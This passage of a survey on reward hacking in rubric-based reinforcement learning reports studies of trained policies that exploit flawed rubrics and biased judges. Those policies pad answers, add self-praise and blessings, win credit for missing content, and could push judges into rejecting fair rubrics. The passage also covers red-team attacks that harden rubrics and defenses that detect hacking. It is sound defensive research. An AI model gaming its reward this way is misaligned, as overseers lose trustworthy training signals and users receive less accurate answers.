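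*C2* gives a policy two ways to influence the criteria. Its rubric writer reads both answers, so the rubrics are response-aware, but this did not make them reliably good. Before the special training, a random rubric raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 61.0% to 62.4% and lowered the weaker Tulu3-8B's from 50.3% to 48.3%.

The other way a model can influence the criteria is by getting the judge to reject the rubric, which would remain possible even if the rubric were written from the question alone. The judge reads the answers before deciding whether to trust the rubric, so an answer that fails a strict but fair rubric could benefit by making the rubric look misleading. The invented policy against writing essays had a similar effect, because it led the judge to conclude that the rule about doing what the user asked no longer applied.

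Kawabata and Sugawara used *C2* to train policies that did better on two public benchmarks than policies trained with an ordinary reasoning judge. But each policy sampled its answers once, before training, and then learned from the judge's fixed preferences among them, so it couldn't try new answers and learn which ones led the judge to reject a rubric. A developer could keep much of the safeguard and stop answers from affecting that decision by having the judge assess the rubric against the question before seeing any answer. The judge would need new training data on whether a rubric fits its question, because *C2*'s labels record whether a rubric helped with one particular pair of answers.

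## What can still go wrong with a fixed rubric, and which further defenses help?

A fixed rubric stops a policy from changing the criteria, but it can still reward bad answers. The grader may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two faults and examined the causes of each.

An analysis of 53,447 grader errors included only cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion and all three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected it. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the training judge credited something the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point instead of the required one.

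GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A stronger grader therefore leaves a policy fewer errors to exploit, but of the same kinds.

The gaps in the rubric were visible even in the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the better training judge. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

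### Why rubrics reward extra content

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Most only checked whether an answer contained something, and these carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to verify a claim, or that penalized unwanted content, carried 8.6%.

All three chest-pain criteria in the first section's table are presence criteria. An answer could meet all three, then say that chest pain is harmless if it fades within minutes, and still score 5/5 because no criterion checks for dangerous mistakes. Under such a rubric, adding material can raise the score and rarely lowers it.

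With training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not train a policy on a more balanced rubric. The LLM judges' preference for the original model's shorter answers is more convincing because such judges often favor long ones.

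One remedy is to add criteria for what an answer should avoid, such as the check for self-evaluation in *AdvancedIF*. Such criteria are hard to make complete, because an expert can list what a good answer should contain but not every way an answer could mislead. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight.

### How soon a policy finds a judge's bias

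Real judges have many biases at once, so researchers can rarely tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the training reward as

reward = rubric score + 0.5 b

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

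They also measured whether successful answers already tended to have the feature. Using answers from the first 60 steps, they divided the odds of finding it in successful answers by the odds of finding it in the rest. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
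| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature was more common in good answers. This is probably because training reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it, so the policy produces the feature and receives the bonus more often. Six runs with one small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that a bias the policy finds late can still do harm. Training on the health data without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bias, which the policy took 460 steps to find, the score fell to 36.1.

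CHERRL adds the bonus directly to the score without changing the criteria, so these runs imitate a biased grader rather than criteria shift. If criteria shift follows the same pattern, a policy would first find features that often accompany good answers, such as worked examples. Developers would also find these the hardest to recognize as a problem.

### Attacking the rubric before training does

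One way to find gaps in a rubric is to look for bad answers that pass it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written from the question alone. An attacker model then writes an answer with a deliberate defect. The attack succeeds if the answer meets every criterion and a separate judge confirms that the defect seriously lowers its quality.

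Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the defective answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The first rubric covered only the name, so the revision added a criterion for the location.

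Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% before repair. The best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0%. On JudgeBench, repair only raised the average number of criteria from 4.36 to 4.66, so longer rubrics don't explain the improvement.

Writing out the defective answers was essential. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. A model that only criticizes its own rubric may suggest changes that penalize good answers.

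Training with the repaired rubrics also produced better models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with a baseline model's, Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training with repaired ones. The researchers call this only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The method also still relies on a model that makes mistakes to confirm defects.

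*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar attack on rubrics that apply to many prompts. For each criterion, an attacker writes answers meant to score well while violating the criterion's intent. An answer counts as an exploit if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and a verifier, which doesn't see the score, confirms the violation. A model then edits the criterion, for example by capping the score when an answer has a certain fault or by stating what should not earn credit.

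These edits reduced the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges and accuracy in predicting human preferences (65.0% before and 64.9% after) hardly changed. A more aggressive version lowered the exploit rate to 29.9% but made the judges agree less. The verifier was itself unreliable. In a calibration test, human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits it reported. Roy and colleagues did not use the rubrics in training.

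Their audit also shows that a developer can't use agreement between judges to tell whether a rubric is safe. Judges can all apply a flawed criterion in the same way. Of the six rubric sources they compared, the one with the second-highest agreement had the highest exploit rate, 51.7%, and the one with the lowest agreement had the lowest, 29.7%.

### When the rubric itself demands a false answer

Some rubrics explicitly reward dishonesty. *ImpossibleRubrics* tests rubrics on questions where the supplied evidence cannot support the answer the user demands. One user asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence contained no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer built around that figure scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that no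 probability could be calculated scored 36.

On 150 such questions, an attacker that could read the rubric wrote a dishonest answer that matched or beat the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on which of 11 models had written the rubric. On 45 especially difficult questions, telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for those by Sonnet 5.

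The rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the exploit rate was 33.3% when Claude Opus 5 decided, 66.7% with a Gemini model and 75.6% with a GPT-5.6 model. Comparing rates from the same deciding model is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

Generated rubrics did better when nobody was attacking them. As described earlier, selecting the top-scoring of five ordinary answers produced a dishonest one in 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. So even an exploitable rubric can be better than none, at least when selection is weak. Training selects much more strongly than this, but a policy usually can't read its rubric as the attackers did and has to find the flaws by trial and error. Its success rate could therefore be higher or lower than in these two tests.

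### Dropping criteria at random

A policy may need many training steps to learn to exploit a flaw in the rubric, and a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward less predictable by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each step. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

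On average, each answer's lead over its group keeps the same sign, but some leads become much less reliable. If half the criteria are dropped at each step, an answer that leads because of a single criterion loses its lead on about half the steps, while an answer ahead on ten criteria usually stays ahead. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows general improvement, although they treat this explanation as an intuition.

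GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for Qwen3-8B. The reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the trained model on benchmarks separate from the training prompts, and the table gives those scores.

| | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, best score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medical, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
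| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the best score but slowed the later decline. On the science benchmark, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The decline was still large with dropout, so developers would also need to stop training in time to avoid it. On medical prompts, the average score late in training was slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with no dropout.

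Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropping criteria at random. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50% and gave better scores late in training, in both subjects and at every model size tested.

The same experiments included POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the policy's current answers differ. The policy's answers therefore affect the weights, even though the text of the rubric is fixed. POW3R had the worst score late in training on the medical benchmark, at 27.0, compared with 28.2 for training with no adjustment. The researchers suspect that it concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game, but they did not test this.

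### Checking that the answer contains what it gets credit for

Neither a better rubric nor dropout corrects a grader that credits missing content. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how often this happens. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything the criterion required while leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 removed only irrelevant general statements, the judges kept the credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. The required content made surprisingly little difference, although some edits may have left traces of it.

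Fan and Yoon's remedy has the judge give three marks for each criterion, and uses the lowest:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the criterion, coverage measures whether it contains the required information or action, and support measures whether the evidence backs it up. If the judge gives marks of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the answer gets only 0.1, the lowest of the three. The same model gives all three marks, so a persuasive enough answer could raise them together.

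As a separate check, a small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer. The developers write these questions before training and discard any that the small model can answer without help. An answer that claims to be complete but leaves out facts would not help the small model answer questions about them.

Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and by 2.59 on a benchmark of dental X-rays. With Qwen3-4B, the whole system scored 13.02 on HealthBench-Hard, and ordinary GRPO scored 10.56. But a different training algorithm with the original judge reached 13.28, so the system's advantage over GRPO doesn't show that its rewards were the best available. Each result comes from a single training run.

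*MetaRubric* also revises its rubrics using the policy's answers, which could give the policy some influence over them. To limit this, a revision may clarify a criterion but not change what the original rubric required, and a separate review checks its meaning. The revision must also bring the judge into closer agreement with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers. During training on HealthBench, the system revised 45.2% of the criteria. Fan and Yoon did not test whether the accepted revisions favored the policy's habits.

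In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, and reduce grader errors by limiting the information given to the grader. For a criterion with a definite target, such as the time on a clock, a language model extracts the value stated in the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model never receives the target, so it can't copy the correct value and attribute it to the answer.

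Other criteria go to a judge that receives the question, the answer and a reference text but not the image. A judge that also had the image might work out the solution itself and give credit for something missing from the answer. The judges that accepted contentless replies in the attack studies may have made a similar mistake.

The system also separates essential criteria from additional ones. If an answer clearly fails an essential criterion, its whole reward is zero, so a friendly tone could not make up for serious inaccuracy.

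On 15 benchmarks, policies trained this way scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies trained only on the correctness of the final answer. Yu and colleagues also report that hiding information and using programs reduced false credit. Their tasks have many details that a program can check, but a program could do much less to help judge a story or advice to a worried patient.

### Knowing when to stop

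Several of these defenses only delay the decline, so it helps to know when it has begun. Regular checks by a strong reference judge can show this, but they are expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric:

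Δ = average of [log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric)]

The logarithms are averages per token. Δ is normally negative, and it rises toward zero as the policy learns to write as if it could see the rubric. In four training runs, Δ correlated with the reference judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them. When the training judge was weak, its own scores kept rising, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop. But the reference judges used the same rubric, so Δ can't be expected to reveal what the rubric leaves out.

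Reading the training logs can reveal problems of either kind. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, and searches for the step at which it became common. The agent was not told which bias the researchers had planted, yet it found the problem in all six affected CHERRL runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by only 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined one step at a time missed the problem in three of the six runs. Each run had a single planted bias, which makes these runs easier to diagnose than ordinary training.

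A developer can also mix in a small share of prompts with known answers, such as mathematics problems that a program can check. A policy gets no reward for refusing to answer or praising itself on those prompts, which discourages these habits on other prompts too. This only works for habits that appear on both kinds of prompt, so a policy could solve the mathematics honestly and still flatter the judge when it gives medical advice.

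### Voting makes a consistent shift more decisive

A judge's criteria vary between attempts, and voting can reduce this variation. DeepSeek-GRM, for instance, can judge the same responses many times, writing new principles each time, and add up the scores. If one set of principles leaves out accuracy, the others will probably include it.

Voting doesn't help if the answer makes the judge leave out accuracy in most of the samples. Averaging more samples gives a more precise estimate of the judge's expected score R(x, y), but that score already includes the effect of the criteria shift.

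Averaging repeated scores reduces the random variation that sometimes lets the better answer win. In the example of accuracy and tone, the less accurate answer y′ has an expected score of 0.72, and y has 0.50. Suppose the scores vary randomly around these values with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the judge scores each answer once, y′ wins about 70% of the time. If it averages 32 scores for each, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks from 0.42 to 0.075, and y′ wins more than 99% of the time.

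The problem can also occur when the judge applies each set of principles to several responses. If an unneeded feature of one response leads the judge to add a criterion for it in most samples, most of the votes will favor that response. Voting among different models would help only if the feature didn't affect them all in the same way.

### Which defenses work with a response-aware judge?

With a response-aware judge, there is no finished rubric to inspect or repair before training, so some defenses are impossible and others are weaker. None of the studies tested these defenses with such a judge, so the table is based on how each defense works.

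| Defense | Would it work with a response-aware judge? |
|---|---|
| Repairing each prompt's rubric before training | No. It needs a rubric that exists before the answers. A developer could only repair the judge's general instructions. |
| Dropping criteria at random | Only if all the answers in a group share one rubric. If each answer has its own, random dropping leaves the average difference between the rubrics in place. |
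| Requiring evidence for each criterion | Yes, for grader errors. The judge would still choose which criteria to check. |
| Checking values with a program | Partly. The targets must come from a source other than the answer. |
| Making some criteria essential | Only if the developer chooses them in advance. Otherwise, an answer could influence which criteria the judge treats as essential. |
| Measuring Δ | No, because the policy needs the rubric before it writes the answer. |
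| Searching the training logs | Yes, especially if the logs include the criteria the judge wrote for each answer. |
| Mixing in prompts with known answers | Yes, for habits that also appear on those prompts. |
| Voting over several sets of criteria | Yes, for random variation. It does not remove a shift that the answer causes in most samples. |
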